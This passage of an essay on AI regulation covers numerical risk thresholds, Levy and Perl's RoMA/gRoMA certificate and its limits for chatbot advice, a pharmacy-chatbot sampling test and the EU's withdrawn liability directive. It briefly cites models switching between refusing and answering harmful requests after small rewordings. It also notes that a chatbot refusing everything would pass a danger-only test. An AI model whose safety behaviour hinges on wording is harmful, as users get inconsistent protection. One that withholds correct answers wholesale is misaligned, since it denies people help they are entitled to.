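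### Putting a number on acceptable risk

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that all the major frameworks leave this uncertain. The EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all require or recommend that organisations manage risk, but none specifies a numerical level of acceptable risk or a way to verify it. Aviation rules specify both, and allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours.

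They propose a two-stage certificate. A public authority first makes the value judgment, and statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA then test whether the system meets it:

1. The authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of variation in the inputs that the system must handle, ε.
2. The developer draws a random sample of inputs that the system classifies correctly, such as photographs in which it detects a pedestrian.
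3. RoMA creates many random variations of each photograph within ε, for example with glare or a scratched lens, and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
4. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, after a mathematical transformation if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a variation would cause an error.
5. gRoMA averages the estimates for all the photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the result is no higher than δ.

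The method needs no access to the inside of the model, so an outside body could repeat the test. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. If p is the average estimated failure rate, n the number of photographs and α the accepted chance that the margin is too small, the system passes when

p + √(ln(1/α) / 2n) ≤ δ.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and adopt aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold. They present this as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for a real braking system. They note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. At 99% confidence, their formula requires about 2.3 quintillion photographs, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. A computer testing a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula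 is very conservative, but a workable certificate at that threshold would need a different bound.

The main empirical support comes from earlier tests on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact failure probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. That is impressive for a quick estimate, but even an error of a hundredth of a percentage point would be far too large to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

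### What a certificate for advice would need

The method would need larger changes before it could cover free-text advice. RoMA requires a fixed set of possible answers with a confidence score for each, but a chatbot can recommend the same dose in thousands of different sentences. RoMA also starts from inputs that the system already gets right. If a chatbot gave the same wrong dose however a customer phrased the question, that question would never enter the sample.

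Variation in how questions are written also causes problems. When researchers added random typing errors to text, language models' scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in one exhaustive test, and the scores usually followed a bell curve when researchers replaced words with similar ones. But Levy and Perl also cite a finding that leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after minor changes in wording. A limit that works on a fixed list of test questions may therefore fail when customers ask the same questions in their own words.

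For a pharmacy chatbot, a simpler test might work better. The regulator would define a dangerous answer, such as a harmful dose or a missing warning about bleeding, and pharmacists would grade a random sample of answers to real questions. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, they would need to grade about 4,600 answers and find none dangerous. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they would need about 2.3 million. Grading the 4,600 answers at one a minute would take a pharmacist about two working weeks.

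Such a test would still have limits. The sample would have to include whole conversations, since people often leave important details out of their first message. A result would no longer apply once the company changed the model or customers started asking different questions. A chatbot that refused everything would also pass, so the regulator would need a second threshold for how often the chatbot withholds correct answers. And a one-in-1,000 rate might be tolerable for mild stomach pain but not for fatal bleeding.

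No statistical method can choose those thresholds. Levy and Perl want regulators to set them after public debate, which seems right, because a company that chooses its own acceptable rate of poisoning has a stake in what that rate is.

### Why lawmakers might leave a gap on purpose

Where no rule limits an AI system's output, general law still applies, as it did to Aesthetify, so the lack of a limit isn't always an oversight. A court can examine what a chatbot told someone without having to predict every harmful answer. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much as it treats human staff. This principle doesn't need a list of forbidden outputs or an update for each new model.

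Early limits can also make bad categories hard to change. The NSW Supreme Court and the FDA could correct early rules that worked badly, but legislatures usually find that harder. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who already criticise the AI Act's risk categories as too rigid.

The EU has deliberately left a gap in its rules on AI liability. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal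 left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI product.

Kokalari's answer is weak on this point because the AI Act doesn't compensate people who follow bad advice. The broader case for relying on general law is stronger, but general law works best when the victim knows about the harm and can afford to sue, or when a consumer association sues instead. A pensioner may never learn that a chatbot wrongly discouraged them from applying for a benefit. Even one who does may decide that a few hundred euros isn't worth a lawsuit, and the new product liability rules won't cover the loss.

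The worry about bad categories also applies more to some limits than others. "Medical advice" is vague, but officials used the category "the final refusal of a benefit" long before AI, and it is unlikely to change much with the next model. Lawmakers who are less sure of a category can give the limit an end date, as the Victorian privacy regulator did with its order to block AI tools.
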